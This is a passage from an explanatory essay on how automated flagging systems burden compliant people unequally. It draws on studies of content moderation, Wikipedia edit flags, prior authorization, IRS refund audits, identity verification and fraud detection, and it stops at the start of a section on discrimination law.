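Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested two-threshold routing on posts whose meaning stayed the same while the language changed. They generated versions of labelled English examples entirely in Tamil, and others that mix Tamil and English, as many bilingual people do online. One harmless example, "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim", became "Muslim aga iruppathil entha problem-um illa" in the mixed version.

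The researchers trained a small multilingual model to detect hate in the English posts only. They then used 738 other English posts to choose the thresholds. Of the settings that wrongly allowed at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly marked at most 10% of harmless posts as hateful, they took the one that needed the fewest reviews. The resulting thresholds were 0.031 and 0.80. They kept these fixed for the test, which used 3,017 posts in each of the three versions. (The study calls the top outcome a "flag", but it is an automatic verdict and doesn't send the post to a reviewer.)

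| | English | Tamil-English | Tamil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Harmless posts automatically marked as hateful | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Hateful posts automatically allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Mixing the languages more than doubled the share of posts sent to review. Of the harmless posts the system had allowed in English, it sent 34% to review in their mixed form. The share of harmless posts wrongly marked as hateful also rose by half, to slightly above the 10% limit the researchers had set on English posts. A platform that tested only in English would think it was within its limit.

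The last row shows a real benefit, since more of the hateful posts reached a reviewer or were stopped. But the platform gets this benefit by treating a way of writing as a reason for caution. As a result, the harmless authors wait longer and, if they mix languages, receive more false verdicts.

The results for Tamil were different. The system sent nearly two thirds of Tamil posts to review, but it was slightly less likely to mark harmless posts as hateful than it was in English. When a system is less familiar with a language, the main effect can therefore be delay rather than more false accusations, and a comparison of false verdicts would miss that delay.

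Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues tried two other routing rules. One reviews every post when the model's confidence in its verdict is below 96.5%. On mixed posts, this cut the share of harmless posts wrongly marked as hateful from 10.4% to 3.2%, but raised the review rate to 41.7%. The other compares the system's actions on the English and mixed versions of a post and sends the post to review if they differ. It wrongly marked 4.6% of harmless posts and reviewed 35.5% of all posts. In practice, it would need a translation of each post. Both rules prevent some wrong verdicts but add waiting, mostly for people who were already waiting more.

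The choice of model matters a great deal. One alternative sent every post to review in both English and the mixed form, which treated the two equally but didn't help select which posts to review. Another wrongly marked 43.6% of harmless mixed posts as hateful, compared with 2.9% of harmless English ones.

These figures are evidence that such instability can happen, but not of how often it happens on real platforms. Software generated the mixed posts, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of the first batch for problems such as a changed meaning. Even the English posts come from a benchmark built to test detectors on text written by language models. The study covers one pair of languages and small detectors, and a current large model trained on plenty of Tamil would probably do better. The study also has no data on who writes each way, so it shows a difference between ways of writing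 but not which communities would be harmed.

### Confident mistakes about groups

Sending posts to human reviewers when the model is unsure helps only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and compared the results with human labels. The table shows two of their four datasets. Civil Comments contains long, mostly explicit comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains partly machine-written statements whose hatefulness is often only implied.

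| Service | Civil Comments: harmless posts wrongly classified as hateful | Civil Comments: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: harmless posts wrongly classified as hateful | ToxiGen: hateful posts missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
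| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

(OpenAI's figure of 33.2% is probably a slip. The accuracy that the audit reports for the same test implies that it missed about 54%.)

The auditors compared posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. The services were generally most accurate on posts about women. Google's service wrongly classified up to 99% of harmless ToxiGen posts about some groups, most often posts about Jewish and disabled people. The services also tended to miss hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latinx people, so members of those groups could complain that other people's posts get too little scrutiny.

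Hartmann and colleagues tested moderation services by replacing the word for a minority with the word for a majority and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service, while words for Latinx people often lowered it. The services also misjudged counter-speech, which argues against hate, and slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed. They may therefore treat someone who quotes an insult to object to it the same way as the person who wrote it.

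Some websites let such a service decide automatically and ask a moderator only about posts close to the threshold. If a harmless post gets a wrong score far from the threshold, no moderator sees it to correct the mistake. Moving the threshold wouldn't fix Google's service either. On Civil Comments, it scored a randomly chosen hateful comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random scoring.

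The audit used only English posts and ran from March to August 2024, so the services may have changed since. The groups it compares are the people mentioned in posts, who may not include the author. Half the posts in each dataset were hateful, far more than on an ordinary platform, so a site can't use the figures to estimate how many of its own flags would be wrong.

### When referral to people widens a gap

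*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines *selective classification*, in which a model keeps the cases it is confident about and refers the rest. The study used five datasets, one of which contained 448,000 online comments that a model sorted into toxic and harmless. Average accuracy on the cases the model kept rose in all five datasets.

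The group on which the model had been least accurate often gained little when the model referred uncertain cases. On a language task, referring half of the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next least accurate group's rose from 77% to 95%. On the online comments, the least accurate group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On a task of identifying hair colour in photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the model referred more cases, because the model's most confident judgements about the group were the most likely to be wrong.

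The *margin* helps explain why. It is the model's confidence in a case, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Referring uncertain cases removes those with margins closest to zero, on both sides. The predictions that remain are mainly correct if most of the group's margins are positive, and mainly wrong if most are negative. The table shows what happens to three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with the same spread, when the model refers every case with a margin between −1 and 1.

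| Accuracy before referral | Share of cases referred | Accuracy on the cases kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 84% | 48% | 96% |
| 60% | 67% | 68% |
| 40% | 67% | 32% |

Referral cuts the first group's error rate by almost three quarters but the second's by only a fifth, although the second group has more of its cases referred. The third group would have done better if the model had referred nobody on the basis of confidence. Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a broad class of symmetrical curves.

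They also found a way to narrow the gap. When they first trained models to be about equally accurate on all groups, referral improved accuracy for every group. This training requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and platforms often don't have that information.

### Taking the reviewer into account

These accuracy figures leave out the referred cases, whose outcome depends on the reviewers. Madras and colleagues argue that a model's decision to refer a case should therefore depend partly on how good the reviewer is. An ordinary referral rule compares the model's likely error with a fixed penalty for each referral. Their method, *learning to defer*, adds the reviewer's likely error to that penalty.

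Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of posts in a dialect and 10% of other posts, while moderators are wrong about 30% of the dialect posts and 5% of the others. A rule based on the model's uncertainty sends mainly dialect posts to moderators, which makes the results worse. Learning to defer leaves the dialect posts to the model and sends moderators some of the others. Madras and colleagues report that, in tests with simulated reviewers, this approach made the whole system more accurate or fairer even when the reviewers were biased. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) extended the approach to several reviewers with different strengths and biases. The extended method improved accuracy and fairness on a content moderation dataset, again with simulated reviewers.

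This research is promising for final decisions but barely addresses waiting. Madras and colleagues, for instance, measure fairness by the errors in the system's final output, and they penalize every referral equally, no matter who has to wait. A system could therefore improve its fairness score by sending one group to accurate but slow reviewers much more often. A designer could add a separate penalty for unequal waiting, but would then have to choose how much delay to accept to prevent a wrongful removal.

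In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) add another ground for referral: a prediction that looks unfair. Their method looks for patterns of discrimination in the model's predictions, then compares the person with similar people from favoured and other groups. If the prediction looks unfair but confident, it normally goes to a human reviewer with an explanation. If it looks both unfair and uncertain, the method reverses it. The person referred may get a better decision, but still has to wait because of a fault in the model.

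### What reviewers do with a flag

All these methods rely on people to correct the model's mistakes. Ugale (2026) warns in *Bias in the Loop* that fraud examiners may rely too heavily on a risk score or look for familiar patterns of fraud. Ugale bases this warning on an argument about how people work under pressure, not on measurements. Hiding the score from staff, as Britain's benefits department does for advances, guards against relying too heavily on it.

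That may not be enough, because the mix of cases in a queue can also affect judgement. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first tested which cases three referral methods select. When they made one category of tweet scarce in a hate speech detector's training data, that category's share of the referred tweets rose from about half to about 90%. The scarce category was a label such as "offensive", not a social group, but the same mechanism fills a queue with unfamiliar language.

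Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. People who saw mostly one category, whether smooth or not smooth, were less accurate on that category than people who saw a balanced mixture. They probably expected a mixture and began to doubt correct answers that kept repeating. If moderators behave the same way, a queue of mostly harmless posts could lead them to see hate where there is none. This is a large extrapolation from amateurs classifying galaxies, and studies of airport screening and mammography have found the opposite error, with people missing rare targets. Still, Pesenti and colleagues show that a reviewer's accuracy can change with the mix of cases, so a designer can't measure it once and build that number into the system.

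### The effect of flags on Wikipedia

The best evidence from a real system is in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021). On Wikipedia, volunteers review each other's edits and can undo (*revert*) bad ones. They tend to be wary of *unregistered* editors, who appear under an internet address, and of registered editors with no *user page*, Wikipedia's version of a profile. A tool introduced on many language editions puts coloured flags next to edits that a model scores as probably damaging. The researchers asked whether the flags increase or reduce this wariness.

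The tool flags an edit as "maybe", "likely" or "very likely" damaging only if its score passes the threshold for that label. Edits just below and just above a threshold should be almost equally good, so a jump in reverts at the threshold measures the flag's effect. This method is called a *regression discontinuity design*. The researchers compared edits within 0.03 of each threshold on 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020, and counted reverts by other people within 48 hours.

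At the "maybe damaging" threshold, flagging raised an edit's chance of being reverted from under 6% to about 17%. The table shows average estimates for different editors from the study's model for English Wikipedia.

| Threshold | Editor | Reverted just below it | Reverted just above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
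| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Without a flag, volunteers were about three times as likely to revert an unregistered editor's edit as a registered editor's at the "maybe" threshold, and more than twice as likely at the "likely" threshold. Flagging the edits brought the rates much closer together. The flags seem to have drawn attention to doubtful edits by registered editors, whom volunteers usually trusted.

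The results for user pages were the opposite. At the "maybe" threshold, the gap between editors without a page and those with one grew from 1.6 to 10.7 percentage points. At the two higher thresholds, the study found no clear difference in the flag's effect. The registration result also reversed at the "very likely" threshold, where a flag had a larger effect on unregistered editors. That estimate is less reliable because bots automatically revert such edits on some editions.

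The study also looked for unfair reverts by counting those that a third person undid. Among reverted edits by unregistered editors, the share whose revert was undone fell from 3.1% to 2.8% at the "likely" threshold and from 3.3% to 2.9% at the "very likely" one. The study found no detectable change for editors without user pages. The differences are small, and they may not reflect fewer unfair reverts, because a third person who sees the flag may be less willing to defend the edit.

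TeBlunthuis and colleagues consider the registration result evidence that flags can reduce unequal treatment. It is good evidence of how volunteers respond to a flag, but three facts limit what it shows about fairness. The gap narrowed because registered editors had more edits reverted, not because unregistered editors had fewer reverted. The model also overestimates the damage done by unregistered editors, so their edits are probably better than registered editors' edits with the same score, and equal revert rates would still be too harsh on them. Finally, about 87% of the edits near the "likely" threshold came from unregistered editors, so they attract far more flags, even though each flag may affect them less.

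The design cannot show what would have happened without the tool, because volunteers might have spent their time on other edits. It does show how arbitrary a threshold can be, since two almost identical edits can have very different chances of being reverted. The researchers point to another Wikipedia tool, Huggle, which avoids this by sorting edits by score and letting volunteers work down the list.

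### Extra review for prominent accounts

More scrutiny can also be a privilege. Meta's cross-check programme gave posts by selected politicians, celebrities and other prominent users an extra human review before Facebook or Instagram could remove them. Meta could remove an ordinary user's post immediately for the same violation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020.

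Meta said the programme was meant to prevent mistaken removals. Its Oversight Board, which examines the company's moderation decisions, concluded in December 2022 that the programme appeared to serve business interests more directly. The board found that decisions on these posts took more than five days on average, and that harmful posts could stay up in the meantime.

The effect of a check depends on what happens to the post during the review. On Facebook, the delay helped celebrities and harmed the people their posts attacked, so simply counting reviews would wrongly place celebrities among the most heavily burdened users. The author of a mixed Tamil-English post may not notice a review if the platform leaves the post visible, but if the platform holds it back, an announcement of tonight's meeting may not appear until tomorrow.

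### Delays hidden inside an error rate

This rule usually works against patients. Many American health insurers require *prior authorization*, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. The company Anterior sells a system that reads medical records and recommends either approving a request or escalating it to a human reviewer. It never recommends a refusal, so the main harm it can do to a patient who qualifies is to cause a delay.

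Anterior's own staff tested its automated prior authorization system for fairness. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compared the system's recommendations with the judgements of trained nurses in 7,166 cases.

| | Nurse would approve | Nurse would escalate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System approves | 2,901 | 230 (false approvals) |
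| System escalates | 203 (unnecessary escalations) | 3,832 |

The evaluation adds the two kinds of mistake together to get an overall error rate of 6.0%, then compares this rate between groups. The rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and the differences by age and type of insurance were just as small. Selvaraj and colleagues conclude that there was no meaningful disparity on these traits.

But the two mistakes have opposite effects on patients. A false approval lets someone have a treatment without the further review that the nurse thought necessary, while an unnecessary escalation makes someone who qualifies wait. Suppose the system makes 60 mistakes among 1,000 men and 60 among 1,000 women, but 50 of the mistakes about men are false approvals and 50 of those about women are unnecessary escalations. The error rates are identical, yet five times as many women as men wait unnecessarily.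 This difference could not show up in the published comparison, which doesn't break down each kind of mistake by group.

The evaluation also allows a generous margin, treating a gap between groups as negligible if it is confidently below five percentage points. Only 2.8% of all cases were escalated unnecessarily, so even if the company tested these escalations separately, a system could pass while needlessly escalating 1% of one group's cases and 4% of another's.

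Selvaraj and colleagues have a good reason for not simply comparing approval rates, since medical needs and guidelines differ by age and sex. That reason supports comparing mistakes, but it doesn't justify adding different kinds of mistakes together. They acknowledge that the evidence on race is inconclusive, because the records gave race for only about 920 patients, 164 of whom were not white. The company already has the data to report unnecessary escalations by sex and age, separately from other mistakes, as a share of the requests a nurse would have approved. That share was 6.5% across all patients.

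## How heavy a check is

Counting unnecessary escalations separately would show how many patients waited needlessly, but not how badly the wait affected each of them. One might have been comfortable at home and another in pain. Rates and shares count every check equally, so they can miss unfairness in how burdensome the checks are.

The public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, in *Administrative Burden* (2018), divide the burdens of dealing with the state into three kinds. *Learning costs* are the effort of finding out what the agency wants. *Compliance costs* are the time and money spent providing it, and *psychological costs* include stress and shame. A check can also cause delay, and people lose money if it leads them to give up on a claim they were entitled to.

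Suppose two parents get the same letter asking for proof that a child lives with them. One forwards it to her accountant, who already has the school records. The other has moved twice since the tax year in question and reads little English. He either loses a day's pay collecting documents or doesn't reply. If he doesn't reply, he spends less time on the check than she does, so an agency that measured only hours would conclude that his burden was lighter.

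### Refunds on hold

American tax refunds show how much can depend on the steps after a flag. Besides selecting returns for audit, the IRS uses filters to detect identity theft, where a criminal files in someone else's name to collect a refund. The agency holds a flagged return until the taxpayer proves who they are by phone, online or at an office. It sends one letter asking for this proof and doesn't follow up.

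The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent organisation within the IRS, says in its *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) that the filters had selected about 2.6 million returns by 18 April of this year's filing season. By then the IRS had released about 1.2 million of the refunds, 887,000 after taxpayers verified their identity and 269,000 based on its own records. It had confirmed 59,000 thefts.

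The IRS had therefore released about 20 refunds for every theft it confirmed. This ratio doesn't measure how often the flags were right, because about 1.4 million cases were still open and a thief has little reason to answer the letter. But even if all the open cases were thefts, 44% of the flags would have been wrong.

Taxpayers who tried to verify by phone had trouble getting through. Employees answered 19% of the line's 2.4 million calls, after an average wait of 20 minutes. If every call had the same chance of success, a person who kept trying would need about five calls on average. A separate line for callers abroad handles fewer than 1% of the calls. Of the callers who reached the queue, 85% got through to an employee on that line, compared with 21% on the main one. Two people flagged by the same filter could therefore face very different burdens depending on which number they had to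 call.

Even after verification, a second set of filters may stop the return to check the taxpayer's income. Counting returns suspended for any reason, including simple errors, about 1.1 million people got their refunds later than the IRS's normal processing time, with an average wait of about five and a half weeks.

Most taxpayers had no such trouble, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service credits the IRS with a better season than expected. But Erin Collins, who heads the service, says in its *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026) that people who fall outside the automated channels often need help most. She mentions people who are elderly or disabled, speak limited English, or lack a bank account or reliable internet access. An online identity check is quick for someone with a smartphone and a fixed address, but some of these people can't use it at all.

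### What happens to families after an audit

An audit by mail requires more than proof of identity. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, used data on returns from 2008 to 2015 to study how these audits affect people who claim the EITC, the tax credit for low-income workers.

When the IRS sends its first letter, it freezes the refund and gives the claimant 30 days to reply. It may ask for a birth certificate to prove that a child is a relative, and school records to prove where the child lived. No single official handles the case, so a claimant who calls again may have to explain everything from the start. If the claimant never replies, the audit lasts about six months. Anyone who loses the credit must file an extra form to claim it again, and some tax software can't submit that form electronically.

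Among the audited wage earners in the study, the average refund was about $5,700 and the average income was about $17,100 a year, so the IRS was holding the equivalent of four months' income.

The IRS picks returns that look risky, so comparing audited claimants with everyone else would be misleading. But chance also plays some part in selection, partly because the number of returns arriving varies during the season. Guyton and colleagues used this to compare about 510,000 audited returns with 981,000 that had similar warning signs but were not audited. They estimated each return's probability of an audit, *p*, and gave audited returns a weight of 1/*p* and the others 1/(1 − *p*). For example, an audited return that had a 25% chance of an audit counts as four, because three similar ones probably were not audited. The weighting makes the two groups alike in everything the researchers could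 observe.

A year later, about 65% of unaudited people claimed the credit, and the rate among audited people was about 30 percentage points lower. Audited people's refunds were $1,700 to $1,800 lower on average that year. Over seven years, audited people with self-employment income lost about $5,200, and audited wage earners lost about $7,000. Some of the money went to other people, often because someone else claimed the child. Counting those claims, the gap in claim rates was about 20 points.

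The audits worked as intended if the people who stopped claiming the credit were not entitled to it, but the IRS often didn't find out whether they were. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people with self-employment income and the second is for wage earners. The changes are in percentage points, relative to unaudited people.

| Result of the audit | Share of audits | Change in claiming a year later, matched sample | Change in claiming a year later, wider sample |
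| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter never delivered | 11% / 11% | −31 / −28 | −21 / −16 |
| No reply | 43% / 42% | −35 / −31 | −25 / −24 |
| Credit refused, claimant agreed | 14% / 16% | −33 / −40 | −24 / −32 |
| Credit refused, claimant did not agree | 24% / 22% | −31 / −29 | −22 / −22 |
| Credit allowed in full | 8% / 9% | −9 / −7 | −2 / +5 |

More than 90% of the audits ended with the claimant losing the whole credit, but in over half, the IRS had no reply to evaluate. Claims fell almost as much among people who never received the letter as among people who answered and lost. Losing the refund may therefore have discouraged people more than anything the IRS told them about the rules.

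The last row matters most for fairness to compliant people, because it covers claimants whom the IRS cleared. In the matched sample, even they became less likely to claim. Guyton and colleagues take this as a sign that being audited can put people off claiming, but the evidence is weak. In the wider sample, the drop almost disappears for people with self-employment income and becomes a rise for wage earners. The matched sample is the better comparison, but even there people weren't cleared at random, so those who were may have differed from the rest in other ways.

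There is better evidence that audits discourage the wrong people. The claimants with the highest predicted chance of an audit were the most likely to keep claiming after one. If those predictions are good at identifying who breaks the rules, the audits had the least effect on the people the IRS most wanted to deter.

Audited people also became less likely to file a tax return at all, including people whose employers had already withheld tax from their pay. Some of them were probably owed that money back, whether or not they qualified for the credit. Guyton and colleagues can't tell how many, because they lacked some of the information needed to calculate what each person was owed.

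### Proving identity with a selfie

Many agencies and banks now ask people to photograph an identity document and then their own face. Software checks that the document is genuine, that the faces match and that the person is really there. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports how often this went wrong in tests by the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to US government agencies.

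From August 2023 to April 2024, 3,991 people tried products from five companies, in random order, using their own phones. All of them were who they said they were, so every rejection was a mistake. (The study calls this a false negative rate because it treats a successful match as the positive result. In the terms used for checks, it is a false positive rate.)

The researchers compared rejection rates by race, gender, age and skin tone. To allow for chance, they repeatedly drew new samples from their data and recorded how far the most unusual group was from the average each time. They used these distances to set a margin around each product's average rejection rate, and called the product inequitable if any group's rate fell outside it. The companies appear under code names.

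| Product | Genuine people rejected | Range counted as equitable | Groups outside the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black people and people with darker skin, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

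(The study prints 63.1% as the upper limit for Hedgehog, but its own margin gives 61.3%.)

Even the best product rejected one genuine person in ten. Hedgehog rejected more than half of genuine people, yet no group fell outside its range, which shows that equal treatment can mean little when everyone is treated badly.

The ranges are also so wide that Badger could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another without failing the test. Fatima and colleagues note that people with darker skin came close to the upper limit on Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger as well, so this group did badly, or nearly so, on four of the five products. These results aren't independent, because the same people tried all five, but the pattern is more worrying than the single significant finding alone.

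The failure rates may not match those in ordinary use. Participants didn't learn whether they had passed, so they couldn't try again after a rejection as a real applicant might. The results also leave out people who abandoned the study, and those people may have found the technology harder to use.

The study measured how often people fail, but not what happens to them next. If the fallback is a five-minute video call, a 10% failure rate may be tolerable. If it is a trip to an office, it could take a city resident an hour and someone in a remote area a day.

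### Combining the chance and the cost

The simplest way to measure the burden on honest people is to multiply the chance of a wrongful check by its average cost:

**expected burden per compliant person = false positive rate × average cost of a wrongful check**

The agency's system wrongly flags 5.5% of compliant people in group A and 15.2% in group B. Suppose a check takes two hours for people in A and six for people in B, perhaps because fewer people in B have the documents at home.

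| | Group A | Group B | B compared with A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 5.5% | 15.2% | 2.8 times |
| Time per check | 2 hours | 6 hours | 3 times |
| Expected burden per compliant person | 6.6 minutes | 55 minutes | 8.3 times |
| Total time spent on wrongful checks | 840 hours | 1,680 hours | 2 times |

The gap in false positive rates is less than three to one, but the gap in burden is more than eight to one. Even if the false positive rates were equal, honest people in B would still bear three times the burden.

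About 85% of compliant people in B spend no time on checks and the others spend six hours, so nobody spends the average time. An agency should therefore report how heavy its worst checks are as well as the average.

The same calculation appears in research on *recourse*, which means the steps a person can take to reverse an automated refusal. A rejected borrower might have to pay off a debt, for example. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, use a measure called *social burden*, which they credit to a 2019 paper by Milli and others. It covers people who deserved approval in the first place:

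social burden = (1 − true positive rate) × average cost of recourse for qualified people who were refused.

"Positive" here means approval, so one minus the true positive rate is the share of qualified people the system refuses. Replacing "qualified" with "compliant" and "refuses" with "flags" turns this formula into the expected burden above.

Barrainkua and colleagues also define a broader measure that includes everyone who is refused, qualified or not. For checks, it is the selection rate multiplied by the average time a check takes, which is 9 minutes in A and 72 minutes in B, or eight times as long. The broader measure suits an agency that can't tell which flagged people were compliant.

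They give two reasons why recourse can be unequal. The system may require different things of different groups, or it may require the same thing of everyone when some find it much harder. For instance, it may tell all rejected students to retake a test, which is easier for those whose families can pay for a tutor.

Aiming only to close the gap can make matters worse. The agency above could equalise the burden by making each check in A take nearly 17 hours. Barrainkua and colleagues saw this happen when they adjusted a model, using a standard income dataset, to have equal true positive rates for men and women. The model equalised the rates by approving almost nobody, and the burden on the worse-off gender rose under all three methods they tried for suggesting recourse.

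They instead try to minimize the burden on the worst-off group. They train a model, calculate the burden its mistakes would place on each qualified person, and retrain it with more weight on the people who would bear the most. In their main tests, this cut the worst-off group's burden by 27% to 45% without reducing the model's overall accuracy. The gap between groups sometimes grew because the other groups' burdens fell even more.

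The researchers measured the difficulty of a change as the mathematical distance between a person's present details and the details that would win approval. They didn't measure how many hours or how much money the change would take, so the experiments can't show whether the method would help the people for whom the same change is hardest.

### Protecting customers and inconveniencing them

Checking nobody would score best on a measure of burden that counts only wrongful checks, because such a measure leaves out the victims of missed fraud. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, more than 500,000 Americans whose identities were stolen are waiting for the IRS to sort out their tax accounts, and the average wait is about 20 months. A stronger filter might have spared some of them this wait.

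Card payments involve the same conflict, and here the person checked is often also the person protected. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues, 2024) divides fairness measures into two families. *Protection* measures compare the share of fraud the system catches against each group, and *quality of service* measures compare how often it raises false alarms for each group. A bank could do well on one and badly on the other, for example by catching the same share of fraud against women and men but blocking women's honest payments more often.

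The researchers audited models for gender differences on two sets of simulated card payments. They first applied one threshold to everybody, chosen so that the system flagged five honest payments for each fraudulent one. This threshold protected men and women about equally well, but false alarm rates differed between them.

That difference was easy to miss because false alarms are rare. If a system flags 0.2% of men's honest payments and 0.3% of women's, the gap is a tenth of a percentage point, but women's honest payments are 1.5 times as likely to be flagged. Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore divided each gap by the larger of the two rates, which gives 33% in this example, and treated anything above 5% as significant. This cut-off is a convention and doesn't test whether the gap could be due to chance.

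They then gave men and women separate thresholds, so that both had the same number of false alarms for each fraud caught. When they allowed few false alarms, the system caught clearly different shares of the fraud against men and women, so the inequality had shifted from inconvenience to protection. Removing gender from the data didn't help with either problem.

The audit can't show how real banks treat men and women, because the gaps it found depend on how the simulations generated the payments. It measures the size of each gap but doesn't show which gender is worse off. Featurespace, which sells fraud detection software, employed several of the researchers and funded the work. Even so, the study makes a good case for reporting protection and inconvenience separately.

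It also recommends looking at cardholders as well as single payments. If each honest payment has an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, someone who makes 100 honest payments has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. At 1% per payment, the chance is 63%. A blocked payment for food or medicine can be an emergency, while one for a watch is usually just annoying.

### Who decides what a burden is worth

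The organisation running the checks usually decides how to weigh them. *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (M Y, Ravindran and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for online payments, developed at the software company Adobe, that sets a separate threshold for each country to bring error rates closer together. The business chooses whether to equalise the rate of false alarms across countries, the share of fraud caught, or both. It also chooses whether to put more weight on avoiding false alarms or on catching fraud.

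M Y and colleagues say that turning away a genuine customer costs much more than letting a fraudster through, and that the costs differ between electronic and physical goods. These are costs to the seller, so they include a customer who couldn't buy a train ticket to a funeral only if she shops elsewhere next time.

The choice of weights can greatly change the result. Suppose the agency with groups A and B values people's time at what they earn, £60 an hour in A and £15 in B. A check then costs £120 in A and only £90 in B, so the agency could claim that its checks are lighter on B. B's expected burden falls from 8.3 times A's to about twice A's.

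Now suppose the agency values everyone's time at £15 an hour but also counts lost benefits. If one in ten wrongly flagged people in B gives up an award worth £1,500, and nobody in A does, the average cost of a wrongful check is £240 in B and £30 in A. The expected burden in B becomes 22 times that in A.

Valuing time by earnings is standard in some economic work, but it is a poor choice here because it treats wasting a poor person's time as a smaller loss than wasting a rich person's. There is good reason to count lost awards, since the programme exists to pay people what they are entitled to. But agencies rarely know how many eligible people gave up. As with unanswered audit letters, they may even record these people as correctly flagged, which leaves them out of the count of wrongful checks.

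No formula can settle these choices, but an agency could publish the hours people spent on a check, the delay and the share of people who never replied, separately for each group, so that others can apply their own weights. It would have to ask the people it checks how long they spent, because its own records show only when documents arrived.

### Making checks lighter

An agency can reduce the burden by flagging fewer compliant people or by making each check easier. The example above shows why making checks easier deserves more attention. If the agency lowered B's false positive rate to A's at the same hit rate, it would catch only 43 of B's 160 wrong claims instead of 120, and the expected burden in B would fall from 55 minutes to about 20. If it instead helped people in B finish a check in two hours, as people in A do, the burden would fall to 18 minutes and the agency would still catch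 120 wrong claims.

A check is easiest on the person concerned when the agency can finish it without them. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that the IRS used only its own records to release about 10% of the returns its identity theft filters selected this season, up from about 1% a year earlier. As a result, many people did not have to phone the agency.

Such improvements may help one group more than another. Suppose the agency's own records let it clear half of the wrongly flagged people in A before contacting them, but only a fifth of those in B, whose records are less complete. The expected burden falls to about 3 minutes in A and 44 in B. Everyone is better off and the difference in minutes is smaller, but the ratio of B's burden to A's rises from 8 to 13. Blocking the change because of that ratio would help nobody, though the agency would have a strong reason to improve its records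 on B next.

An agency may also make more checks when each one becomes easier to carry out. If each check in B took a third as long but the agency wrongly flagged three times as many people, the expected burden would be back at 55 minutes. This risk is greatest when a check is easy for the agency but not for the person, as with EITC audits by mail.

Much of the burden of those audits comes from the frozen refund, not the paperwork. For the audited wage earners Guyton and colleagues studied, the EITC made up about $3,500 of the average $5,700 refund. The IRS could hold only the part it doubts and pay the rest at once. This would help less when the IRS also questions other credits for the same child, but a family owed a refund of tax withheld from its wages would still get that money on time.

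## When unequal scrutiny is unlawful

A family whose tax refund is frozen for six months loses something even if the money eventually arrives, but it is less clear whether they can sue. The familiar discrimination cases concern refusals, such as being denied a job or a flat. People who were checked and made to wait, but then received everything they had asked for, were refused nothing, so their case depends on whether the law treats the check itself as a harm. The answer varies by country, and in the United States it can vary between neighbouring paragraphs of the same statute.

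### Two kinds of discrimination

*Direct discrimination*, which American lawyers call *disparate treatment*, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A benefits agency would do this if its model gave a claimant a higher risk score because she was a woman. With narrow exceptions, an organisation in Britain can't justify direct discrimination, so the agency couldn't defend itself by showing that women's claims were wrong more often.

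*Indirect discrimination*, or *disparate impact*, means applying to everyone a rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage and that the organisation can't justify. A single threshold for all claimants could qualify if far more migrants than citizens score above it.

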